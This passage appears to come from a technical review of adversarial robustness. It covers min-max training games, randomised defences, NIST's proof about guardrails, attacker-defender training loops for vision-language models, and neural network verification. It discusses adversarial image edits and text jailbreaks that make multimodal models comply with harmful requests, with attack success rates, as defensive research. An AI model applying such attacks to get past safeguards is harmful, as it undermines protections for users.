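For a linear classifier, the defender can put a formula for the worst change into the loss and minimise it directly. This also gives zero weight to the non-robust features, so the min-max objective is sound in this setting, and the failure comes from alternating between attacker and defender. On synthetic data with one feature that was right 70% of the time and many weak ones, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. On MNIST images of 0 and 1, at a radius of 64/255, robust accuracy after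 ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for direct minimisation.

How much this matters for deep networks depends on how far the defender moves in each round. On MNIST, the two methods had similar robust accuracy when the defender took one gradient step per round, but differed when it took two or three. Standard adversarial training computes new adversarial examples for every batch and then takes one step, so it is probably close to the harmless one-step case. A loop that fully trains the defender against a frozen attacker is much closer to the setting the theorem describes.

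### Randomised defences

Pinot and colleagues seem to contradict this result, because they prove that their game has no pure equilibrium. The two games differ in the attacker's payoff. Pinot's attacker is penalized for the number of images it changes or for the size of the changes, so it leaves an image alone when no allowed change would fool the classifier. Balcan's attacker faces no such penalty, and the equilibrium depends on the attacker continuing to shift features that the classifier ignores.

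The proof covers two classes. The best attack moves only images close enough to cross the decision boundary, and it moves them onto the boundary or just past it. This leaves a strip next to the boundary with no images of one class, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip. That moves the boundary and exposes other images to attack. Because a new best attack always appears after retraining in this game, Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". But even without an equilibrium, one deterministic classifier could still have the best worst-case performance among deterministic classifiers.

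The second theorem is more useful to a defender because it shows how to improve on any deterministic classifier by mixing it with another. The defender starts with a classifier h₁ and finds h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. If the defender then uses h₁ with a high enough probability and h₂ otherwise, the attacker's best payoff is strictly lower than against h₁ alone.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both players randomise. It illustrates the benefit with data on a line, where half of the data is at 0 with the label −1 and the other half is at −1 and +1 with the label +1. The attacker can move any point by 1. One classifier answers "+1" only on the far left, and another only on the far right. The attacker can fool either classifier on every point. If the defender tosses a coin to choose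 between them, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0, and the error falls from 100% to 75%.

Their main theorem is

inf over μ of max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[loss]

where μ is a probability distribution over classifiers, and Q is a distribution of attacked images in which no image has moved by more than ε. The equality means that the attacker gains nothing from knowing the defender's probabilities in advance. It holds for any bounded, non-negative loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the plain right-or-wrong loss of two-class networks with continuous activation functions. It follows that approximate mixed equilibria always exist, and that exact ones exist when the defender chooses from a finite set of classifiers.

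Finding an equilibrium is much harder than proving that one exists. For L given classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within 2δ + 2M√L/√T of the best mixture after T rounds, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in computing the attacker's best response. With two classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is below 0.03. But δ depends on how far the attack falls short of the true worst case, which nobody can compute for a large deep network, so the guarantee has the same limitation as an attack test.

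The experimental results are weaker than the theory. Pinot's team built a mixture of two CIFAR-10 networks that reached 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. They acknowledged that their method gives no certified accuracy. Meunier's team gained only just over one percentage point, and training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

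Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the adapted PGD attack was a poor test. It follows the gradient of the average loss, which can point between the directions that would fool the individual classifiers, so the attack fools none of them. Suppose that one classifier fails when the attacker moves an image by 0.9 in one direction, another fails at 0.9 in a perpendicular direction, and the L2 budget is 1. Moving the image in either of these directions succeeds half of the time. An attack that starts at the image and follows the average gradient moves diagonally, gets only 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither classifier.

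Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the mixture's members one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy. Under this attack, Pinot's kind of mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network for all five network designs they compared on CIFAR-10. This result removes most of the evidence that the practical method works, though it doesn't refute Pinot's theorem, which assumes exact best responses.

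*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) suggests a likely reason. It proves that a randomised ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. (A deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores can be less robust than all of them.) Pinot's team trained the second network in the ordinary way on images that fooled the first, so the second network was probably weak and made the mixture less robust.

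Some later work tries to avoid relying on secret randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to turn a classifier that adds random noise into a deterministic one by drawing several sets of noise in advance and returning the majority answer across them.

### Why the attacker and the defender need different losses

In Pinot's and Meunier's theorems, both players compete over the error rate itself. Adversarial training can't do that, because each answer is either right or wrong and gives no useful gradient. It uses a smooth surrogate instead, usually cross-entropy, the −ln p loss that PGD increases. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution suits the defender but not the attacker. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so the defender limits the error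 by lowering it, but the attacker can raise it without increasing the error at all.

A version of their counterexample with ten classes shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker can reach two points in the ball:

| Point | Correct label | Highest wrong label | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | Right |
| B | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks point A and reports that the attack failed, although point B is an adversarial example. A longer search would not help, because this happens even if the attacker finds the exact maximum.

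Robey and colleagues give the players different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum, but each player has an objective that suits its goal. For each wrong label j, the attacker looks for the change to the image that maximises the margin, which is the score for j minus the score for the correct label. It then keeps the change with the largest margin. If the true maximum is positive, the change that reaches it is an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images. This training doesn't produce a certificate, because the attacker's gradient steps may miss the largest margin.

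The new method helped most late in training. Networks trained with ordinary PGD often lose robustness if training goes on too long, which researchers call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training's accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 44.36% at the best checkpoint to 42.62% at the last one, while the best version of the new method went from 45.27% to 45.25%. The methods are about equal at their best checkpoints.

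The paper's claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" is too strong. If the surrogate's true maximum at an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the model is still guaranteed to be robust there. Both points in the example are above this value, where the bound is uninformative. The flaw also seems to matter little for good attack tests. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, the margin attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, which already uses score differences in some of its attacks.

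Theorists still disagree about which surrogates reliably lead to the lowest adversarial error. Robey and colleagues cite two groups who claimed that no convex surrogate does so for linear models, and a third group who challenged the claim. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for a non-zero-sum game.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems instead of securing them once. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev gave the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the journal version in May (Vassilev, 2026).

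The theorem concerns a policy Π that blocks certain text prompts, and a checker C_Π, a program that reads a statement T_Π and a proposed proof p. The checker returns 1 only if the statement is true and p proves it. The theorem is:

For any checker C_Π(T_Π, p) there exists a truth T_Π such that C_Π(T_Π, p) ≠ 1 for all p.

The proof adapts an argument by Gregory Chaitin, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Suppose the checker could confirm every true statement of this form. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and print the first x for which the checker confirms the statement. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n this program is shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a prompt that no program of its length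 can print, which is a contradiction. A second theorem establishes the same result for prompts of limited length.

The unprovable truth is therefore about how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past the guardrails. The theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. It also applies to a policy that blocks everything, which no prompt can evade. The version for limited prompts has a further weakness. In one of the two cases in its proof, the statement is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker is correct to reject it.

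Neither theorem rules out certificates for image classifiers. Vassilev analyses text prompts to language models, although he claims that the results extend to every AI system because they all rely on computation. Robustness at one image is a much more limited claim. The perturbation ball around that image contains a finite number of 8-bit images, so a program could in principle check them all, and the only obstacle is running time.

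NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. It recommends that red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) keep searching for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating the guardrails against them, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The long record of broken defences is a good reason to follow this advice for image classifiers too. But unlike adding a prompt to a blocklist, retraining a network on the latest attack can bring back its weakness to an earlier one, as in the two-attack example. Developers should therefore test every update against the old attacks as well as the new one.

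## Experiments with attackers and defenders trained in turn

In standard adversarial training, only the defender learns, while the attacker, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the same rules throughout. Several teams have added a second network that learns to attack, hoping it will find weaknesses that a fixed attacker misses. The early experiments used image classifiers and relied mainly on PGD. The recent ones use vision-language models and give the attacker much more freedom, which makes it harder to say what the defender has become robust to.

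### Learned attackers for image classifiers

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh kept PGD as the attack and added a generator, a network that invents labelled pictures. They had noticed that adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better on their training pictures than on new ones, and they suspected that the training set was too small. The generator trains together with a classifier, which has to tell real pictures from invented ones and label the real ones correctly after PGD has perturbed them. In a final stage, the classifier trains on perturbed pictures, both real and invented.

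On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 53.74% to 57.43% at a radius of about 5/255, and from 23.58% to 30.25% at about 10/255. Clean accuracy barely changed. The attack was the same, so the gains came from the additional training images. The network that holds the CIFAR-10 record also used additional training images, but on a much larger scale.

Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD and were optimistic in expecting other gradient-based attacks to give the same results. In a later comparison of training methods, one network kept 60.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 40.30% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training also doesn't give "certified robustness on training set", as Liu and Hsieh write it does, because PGD can miss the worst change to any picture, including one in the training set.

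In the later comparison, *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to tune PGD. For each picture, this strategy network sets the radius (3 to 15 brightness levels), the step size (1 to 6 levels) and the number of steps (3 to 15). PGD perturbs the picture with those settings, and the classifier trains on the result. Choices such as the number of steps have no gradient, so the strategy network learns by trial and error, and settings that lead to a high reward become more probable.

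The strategy network is rewarded for raising the classifier's loss, like any attacker. It is also rewarded, with a higher weight, if one training step on the perturbed picture makes the classifier perform better against ordinary PGD and on clean pictures. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, because the network is trained partly to help the classifier. Early in training, the network used the whole range of perturbation radii, and by the end it mostly chose large ones.

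Adding the strategy network to three existing training methods raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.75 to 1.89 points on a mid-sized network. On a larger network, the gain over the best earlier result without extra data was only 0.41 points (57.20% to 57.61%), which could be due to chance. Learning the settings worked better than choosing them at random from the same ranges, so the learning itself seems to help. The reward for teaching also helped. On a small network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.06% with the attacker's reward alone to 49.89% with all the rewards.

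Jia and colleagues also prove that their training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights stop lowering the loss. The proof assumes that the attacker's objective has a single smooth peak, which is unrealistic for a neural network. Even if the assumption held, the theorem would only describe how training behaves and would not guarantee the model's robustness on any image.

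### How Adversarial Opponent Training works

Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT) gives the attacker far more freedom. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, first posted as *To Deceive is to Teach?* (Bao, Wang and Tan, 2026). The defender is Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. The attacker is Qwen-Image-Edit, which redraws pictures on request. In one of the paper's examples, a model could tell where a phone was relative to a bottle, but got it wrong after a canister appeared nearby.

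The untrained editor was a poor attacker. When asked to add something distracting to a picture paired with a question about a bicycle, it added a bicycle, which made the question invalid. Bao and colleagues therefore built a starter dataset, AOT-SFT. They took pictures from a spatial-relations dataset by the team behind VStar, a test of fine visual detail, and used an image generator to extend each scene beyond its borders. A larger model then proposed a distracting object and a place for it. The object could not overlap the objects in the question or share their names. They kept a picture only if the defender answered correctly before the addition and wrongly after it.

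After practising on these examples, the attacker goes through three rounds with the defender. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker trains on 300 new pictures while the defender stays frozen. An edit earns nothing if it changes the objects in the question too much. It earns 0.2 if it leaves them sufficiently intact but the defender still answers correctly, and 1 if the defender answers wrongly twice in a row.
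2. The improved attacker produces a large set of edited pictures. The frozen defender answers each one ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and the picture stays in the set only if three to seven of the answers are right.
3. The defender trains on the pictures that remain. A correct answer earns 0.8, plus 0.2 if it is in the requested format.

The rule about two wrong answers adds little. In that step the defender always picks its most probable answer, so the second attempt should repeat the first.

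The filter matters more, because it removes the strongest attacks. If attempts are independent, an edit that fools the defender half the time has an 89% chance of passing the filter, while one that fools it nine times out of ten has a 7% chance. Filtering this way is nearly the reverse of the min-max objective, under which the defender should train on the worst change available.

For training the defender, though, the filter seems reasonable. At round two, the defender answered 184 VStar questions correctly with the filter, 182 when it trained on all the edits, and 174 when it trained on only the hardest ones. Filtering made a difference of only two questions, so the main finding is that training on only the hardest edits is harmful.

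### What clean pictures explain

VStar and HRBench were the main tests of the trained defender. HRBench asks about crowded, high-resolution scenes and comes in a 4K and an 8K version. Bao and colleagues also trained a control model on clean pictures, without any of the attacker's edits. They report percentages, which fit whole numbers of answers:

| Training | VStar (238 questions) | HRBench-4K (800 answers) | HRBench-8K (800 answers) |
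|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 (71.01%) | 513 (64.12%) | 519 (64.88%) |
| Clean pictures | 178 (74.79%) | 574 (71.75%) | 565 (70.62%) |
| AOT, round one | 180 (75.63%) | 571 (71.38%) | 555 (69.38%) |
| AOT, round two | 184 (77.31%) | 576 (72.00%) | 559 (69.88%) |
| AOT, round three | 191 (80.25%) | 579 (72.38%) | 572 (71.50%) |

VStar is larger than the UK AI Security Institute's V*Bench, which has only 191 questions: 115 about attributes such as colour or material and 76 about positions. The test files that craigwu posted as *vstar_bench* contain two further parts, one on reading text and one of questions chosen as hard for GPT-4V. The scores fit 30 questions in the text part and 17 in the hard part, which brings the total to 238. With these sizes, the four category scores add up exactly to the totals in the table.

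AOT's headline gains are 9.24 points on VStar and 8.26 on HRBench-4K. Training on clean pictures alone accounts for 9 of the 22 extra correct answers on VStar, 61 of the 66 on HRBench-4K and 46 of the 53 on HRBench-8K. On HRBench-8K, this clean-picture control beat the first two rounds of AOT. Most of the improvement on HRBench therefore comes from ordinary training on this kind of picture and question.

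That leaves 13 questions on VStar: seven about attributes, four about positions and two from the hard part. We can't tell from the totals how many answers differ between the two models. A net gain of 13 is very unlikely to be chance if they differ on 20 questions, but it could well be chance if they differ on 60. Bao and colleagues give one score per model, so the variation between training runs is also unknown.

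Results on other models make it more likely that the gains come from the edited pictures and not from luck. Bao's team trained four more vision-language models, two from the Qwen3-VL family and two from Google's Gemma 3, on the pictures AOT had produced. After training on the round-three pictures, all four beat their own clean-picture controls on both tests, by 5 to 11 questions on VStar and 13 to 32 answers on HRBench-4K.

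But the attacker never adapted to these four models. It had learned by attacking Qwen2.5-VL, and the four models trained on the resulting data. Their gains are good evidence that the dataset is useful, but much weaker evidence that a model needs an attacker that adapts to it.

One could measure what the loop adds by freezing the first attacker, having it produce as many pictures as the evolving one, and comparing the two resulting defenders. *CoDeL* (2026), a loop for text-based agents, makes a similar comparison by freezing the attacker and the defender in turn. Bao and colleagues instead compare AOT with fixed sets of distracting pictures from other teams. The best of these sets led to 181 correct answers on VStar. On HRBench-4K, all of them led to much worse results than AOT's own clean pictures (at most 537 correct answers, against 574), so the choice of source pictures probably explains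 much of the difference between AOT and the fixed sets.

### The missing attack tests

VStar and HRBench contain ordinary pictures that nobody has altered to fool the model, so the scores above are what classifier research calls clean accuracies. They show that AOT made the model better at hard visual questions, but they don't measure resistance to attack. The other benchmarks, which don't measure it either, show no loss of general ability, whereas adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy.

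Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the trained defender's accuracy on attacked images. The appendix adds detailed settings, scores by category on more benchmarks, and examples of successful attacks. It contains no test against an attacker kept out of training or one designed to fool the final defender. Bao and colleagues don't even report how often their own round-three attacker fools the round-three defender.

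Such a test would be fairly easy to run. The attacker already trains against a frozen defender in every round, so the team could repeat that step against the final defender and count the successful attacks. They could rerun the attackers from rounds one and two to check whether the defender had lost its robustness to earlier attacks, as in the cycling example from game theory. Using an editor from a different model family would test whether the defence relies on features specific to Qwen-Image-Edit's output. The team could also use PGD to attack the pixels directly, the threat that adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders is meant to counter.

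### CEMMA

In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (CEMMA), Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) study jailbreaks, attacks that instead aim to make a model comply with a harmful request. The attacker changes the text that accompanies a picture but not the picture itself. In each of three rounds, the defender trains on all the successful attacks found so far, paired with refusals, and on a much larger number of harmless conversations.

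Unlike AOT, CEMMA comes with results under attack. Shi and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the original, fixed set of attacks. These are the success rates on attacks that they classed as outside the training distribution, so lower is better:

| Model | Training | WR | QR | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 62.5% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fixed attacks | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
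| Qwen3-VL-8B | CEMMA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fixed attacks | 0.0% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CEMMA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.2% |

CEMMA did at least as well as fixed attacks in every column, but the test sets appear to be very small. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the overall attack success rates are consistent with 14 of 67 prompts with no extra training, 6 of 78 with fixed attacks and 2 of 79 with CEMMA. Training on fixed attacks produced most of the drop, and the difference between six successes and two could easily be chance. For LLaVA, the VLGuard figures are consistent with 15 and 13 successes out of 38. The CEMMA version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of the harmless test prompts, of which there were probably 40, so the defence doesn't seem to work by refusing everything.

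"Outside the training distribution" also overstates how much these tests differ from the training data. QR is one of the attack families used in training, and only the benchmark that supplies its prompts is different. WR comes from the same group of attacks as another family used in training. VLGuard is a better test because its harmful prompts were not in training, although its harmless conversations were. Shi and colleagues list a fourth source, HADES, but give no separate result for it.

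All of these test attacks were written in advance. In a separate experiment against a fixed model, Shi's attacker raised its success rate on one benchmark from 38.6% to as much as 78.6% within five rounds. Low success rates for prewritten attacks are therefore weak evidence of how the same search would perform against the finished CEMMA defender, a test Shi and colleagues don't report. The scoring is also somewhat circular, because the language model that developed the training attacks (Qwen3-Max) also judged which attacks succeeded.

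CEMMA's main limitation for vision models is that it keeps the images fixed, so it provides no evidence about robustness to altered images. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves visual attacks unexplored.

### Where these designs fit

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary methods, distinguishes evolutionary adversarial training from co-evolution. Both can use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains the best. In evolutionary adversarial training, the search produces or selects examples for otherwise ordinary training. One method chooses how to mix examples from several attacks, and another evolves geometrically distorted pictures. In co-evolution, the attacker and the defender both change, and each one's progress alters the problem the other has to solve.

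The survey classifies CEMMA as co-evolution. AOT also fits that description, although its attacker and defender both use reinforcement learning. LAS-AT nearly fits, and the survey describes a similar method that uses evolutionary search to adjust PGD's settings during training. Rob-GAN fits least well because its attack does not learn.

CEMMA and AOT also differ in which attacks they use to train the defender. CEMMA's defender trains on an archive of every successful attack so far, which resembles fictitious play and should make it harder for an old weakness to return unnoticed. AOT's defender trains on the latest attacker's images. Its VStar scores rose in every round, but without attack tests they don't show whether it still resists the edits from round one.

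Dong and colleagues complain that studies of evolutionary attacks often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the evolutionary search contributed. The same complaint applies to AOT, whose comparison with other teams' datasets changes both the source pictures and how the distractions arise. Dong and colleagues recommend that a full evaluation state the threat model, the search budget, the stopping rule and the number of independent runs. The budget is especially important for an attacker-defender loop, because surviving 300 attempts per picture is a much harder test for a defender than surviving three.

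### Whether a varied attacker gives general robustness

Bao and colleagues argue that AOT works because its attacks are varied. Their attacker started with examples of added objects only, but later learned to remove objects, replace them, combine several edits and make changes too small to see. They claim this variety prevents the defender from overfitting to one kind of threat and forces it to develop "a more holistic and robust perceptual system".

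The evidence for the attacker's variety consists of example pictures. Bao and colleagues don't report how common each kind of edit was, or what happens when the attacker can only add objects. A direct test of the claim would leave one kind of edit, such as removals, out of training and then measure how often it fools the defender. Someone other than the designers should choose which kind to leave out, because designers may unintentionally pick one that resembles the rest.

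None of the four designs has passed a test like this:

| Design | What the learned part controls | Attacks in the final test | Who chose the test attacks | Stated set of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob-GAN | Extra training pictures | PGD | The designers | L-infinity ball |
| LAS-AT | PGD's radius, step size and number of steps | AutoAttack and others | Mostly other researchers, as a standard test | L-infinity ball |
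| AOT | Edits to the picture | None | Nobody | A similarity rule, only for the objects in the question |
| CEMMA | Text alongside a fixed picture | Prewritten attacks, some related to those in training | The designers, from public benchmarks | None |

LAS-AT has the most convincing test, AutoAttack, because other researchers built it and fixed its settings. However, all of LAS-AT's test attacks stay within the same kind of ball as its training attacks. The results therefore show that the defence works against search methods it didn't train on, but provide no evidence about rotations, added objects or any other kind of change.

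Rob-GAN and LAS-AT limit the attacker to an L-infinity ball, so a verifier could try to check whether the model withstands every allowed change. Among the newer designs, AOT's similarity rule comes closest to defining such a set of changes. It uses SSIM, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two image patches and equals 1 when they are identical. The patch around each object mentioned in the question must score at least 0.3 against the original, which allows considerable changes. The rule doesn't restrict changes outside those patches.

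A proof that the defender's answer stays the same for every picture that satisfies this rule would also cover edits that change the correct answer. If the question asks where the phone is relative to the bottle, the attacker could paint a second bottle on the other side of the phone. This would leave the original bottle untouched but make the question ambiguous, so a sensible answer could count as a mistake. The attacker's reward doesn't include the checks against duplicate objects that are used to build the starter dataset. A model certified for the whole set of allowed pictures would have to ignore some changes that it should notice, like the MNIST model that kept its answer after the digit had changed.

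A narrower rule could avoid this problem, for example by allowing only objects from a fixed list, in places where they can't affect the answer. Researchers would then need a way to check every allowed picture, which more rounds of training don't provide. COLT, a training loop for image classifiers, can produce certificates because it contains a verifier, but these cover only a perturbation ball chosen in advance.

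## Proofs from bounding a network's outputs

The verifier inside COLT, like most verifiers for neural networks, computes a range that contains every output the network could give for images in the ball. Rounding errors aside, the network is robust if the correct label scores highest everywhere in that range, so whether a proof succeeds depends on how closely the range fits the true outputs.

### Intervals, lines and cases

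The verifier must bound the correct label's lead, which is its score minus the score of another label. The network is robust at a picture if the lead over every other label stays above zero throughout the ball.

Most of the networks in this field are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a toy network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both compute ReLU(x), and the lead is

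y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6 = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.6.

The two units always cancel, so y is 0.6 whatever the attacker does. A verifier that treats the units separately misses this.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each unit. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, then its outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constants it adds. IBP then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ each get the range from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the lead is 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4, from h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. No value of x produces that pair, but IBP doesn't track that both units depend on the same x, so the proof fails.

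A linear relaxation keeps track of x. It encloses each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and never falls below x/2. The lowest lead uses the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

y ≥ x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.6 = 0.1.

The x terms cancel and the bound is now positive, so the proof succeeds. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but a slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.4 again, no better than intervals. In a deep network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until the lead has a lower bound that is linear in the pixel values. It then finds the minimum of that bound over the ball with the same arithmetic used for the linear classifier with 1,000 pixels. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

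Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, both units output 0 and y = 0.6. If x is at least 0, both output x, the lines fit exactly, and y = x − x + 0.6 = 0.6. Intervals alone would still give −0.4 in the second case because they treat the two units' outputs as independent. Only units whose inputs can be either negative or positive within the ball need splitting. With 30 such units there can be over a billion cases, so verifiers split the units that seem to affect the bound most and stop as soon as every remaining case has a positive bound.

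### Why exact answers can take so long

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange extended the result to very simple networks in 2021, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The proofs rely on the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems from the field's annual competition that encode logical formulas as networks. Each formula is made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A single unit, ReLU(r − p − q), can check this clause. It outputs 1 when the clause fails (r true, p and q false) and 0 otherwise. More units penalise any input that is neither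 0 nor 1. Proving that there is always some penalty is then the same as proving that the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, and nobody knows how to do that.

The theorem is about the worst case, so verifying a network trained on photographs may be easier than solving a problem constructed to be hard. Certified training depends on that difference.

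### The barrier for units taken one at a time

Enclosing each unit more tightly does not always remove the need for splitting. The tightest convex region around ReLU on the range from −1 to 1 is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and x and above by (x + 1)/2. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, which keeps the minimisation tractable. At x = 0, the triangle allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, so y could be 0.1. The linear relaxation already gave this value, and no method that encloses each unit separately in a convex region can do better. If the constant in the toy network were 0.4 instead of 0.6, every such method would fail, although the true lead would be 0.4 for every x.

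Salman, Yang and colleagues named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). There are two ways around it. One is branch and bound, since each split narrows the ranges and allows a tighter region in each case. The other is to enclose several units together, as Singh, Ganvir and colleagues did in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). A joint region for h₁ and h₂ can encode that they are equal, which gives 0.6 without any split. Doing this for all groups of units would take too much computation, so verifiers add a limited number of joint constraints. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines these constraints with linear bounds and branch and bound.

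Tighter relaxations bring modest gains on networks trained for verification. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a relaxation with curved constraints certified 100 of 200 CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 1/255, while α,β-CROWN certified 98. PGD failed to fool the network on 102 pictures, so at most two more could have been certified. At 2/255, both verifiers certified 79 pictures and PGD also failed on 79, so the network's robust accuracy on this sample is known exactly. The new method took about 305 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, and α,β-CROWN took about 120.

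Interval bounds can be loose for one network and exact for another that computes the same function. For example, a network with no hidden units that always outputs 0.6 computes the same function as the toy network, and its interval bounds are exact. Intervals are also exact for a ReLU network with only positive weights, because raising an input can never lower an output. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as one likes and has nearly exact interval bounds. Intervals are therefore enough in principle to certify a good image classifier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network has a practical size or that training can find it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows, however, that for some simple functions of several inputs, no ReLU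 network has fully exact bounds under any relaxation that treats units one at a time.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in VNN-COMP in July 2026. For each query, a verifier had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. α,β-CROWN won the main track by settling 3,164 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier largely written by an AI model, came a close second with 3,108.

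The largest image network in the competition was VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs. Its size makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because the queries range from changing all 150,528 pixel values to changing a single pixel, which severely limits the attacker. Other queries concerned residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes).

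The competition also included two vision transformers, the design behind most current vision-language models. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed these networks, which were small versions with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. The networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60%, and the perturbation radius was 1/255. The developers had removed images that a quick method could verify and images that PGD could break, so results on the rest don't give a certified accuracy.

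Certified accuracies for whole test sets mostly come from a much smaller seven-layer network called CNN-7. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each of six CNN-7 networks, some wider than usual, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Kaulen then contributed the networks to the competition. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time, but for the wide network at 2/255 the share was 14%.

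Verifying a test set this way is slow but feasible. De Palma estimates about 30 hours for one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, an average of 11 seconds per picture, and acknowledges that this is too slow to certify pictures in real time in a deployed system. Long time limits add little to comparisons between training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy stayed the same, and the total time for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

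### Training networks that are easy to prove

Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. The simplest form of IBP training computes the usual cross-entropy, but with the correct label's lead over each other label replaced by the interval lower bound on that lead. Training minimises the result, which is a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss L*.

The toy network shows how this changes a network. Give its two units adjustable weights:

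y = w₁ReLU(x) − w₂ReLU(x) + 0.6.

With positive weights, the interval lower bound is 0.6 − w₂. If both weights start at 1, the bound is −0.4, and training will raise it by shrinking w₂. At w₂ = 0.2 the bound is 0.4 and the proof succeeds, but the true minimum was 0.6 throughout. Training has made the network's robustness easier to prove without increasing it, and has weakened the network's ability to subtract one signal from another. Image classifiers need subtraction, for example to detect an edge by comparing neighbouring pixels, so this is probably one reason why certified training reduces clean accuracy so much.

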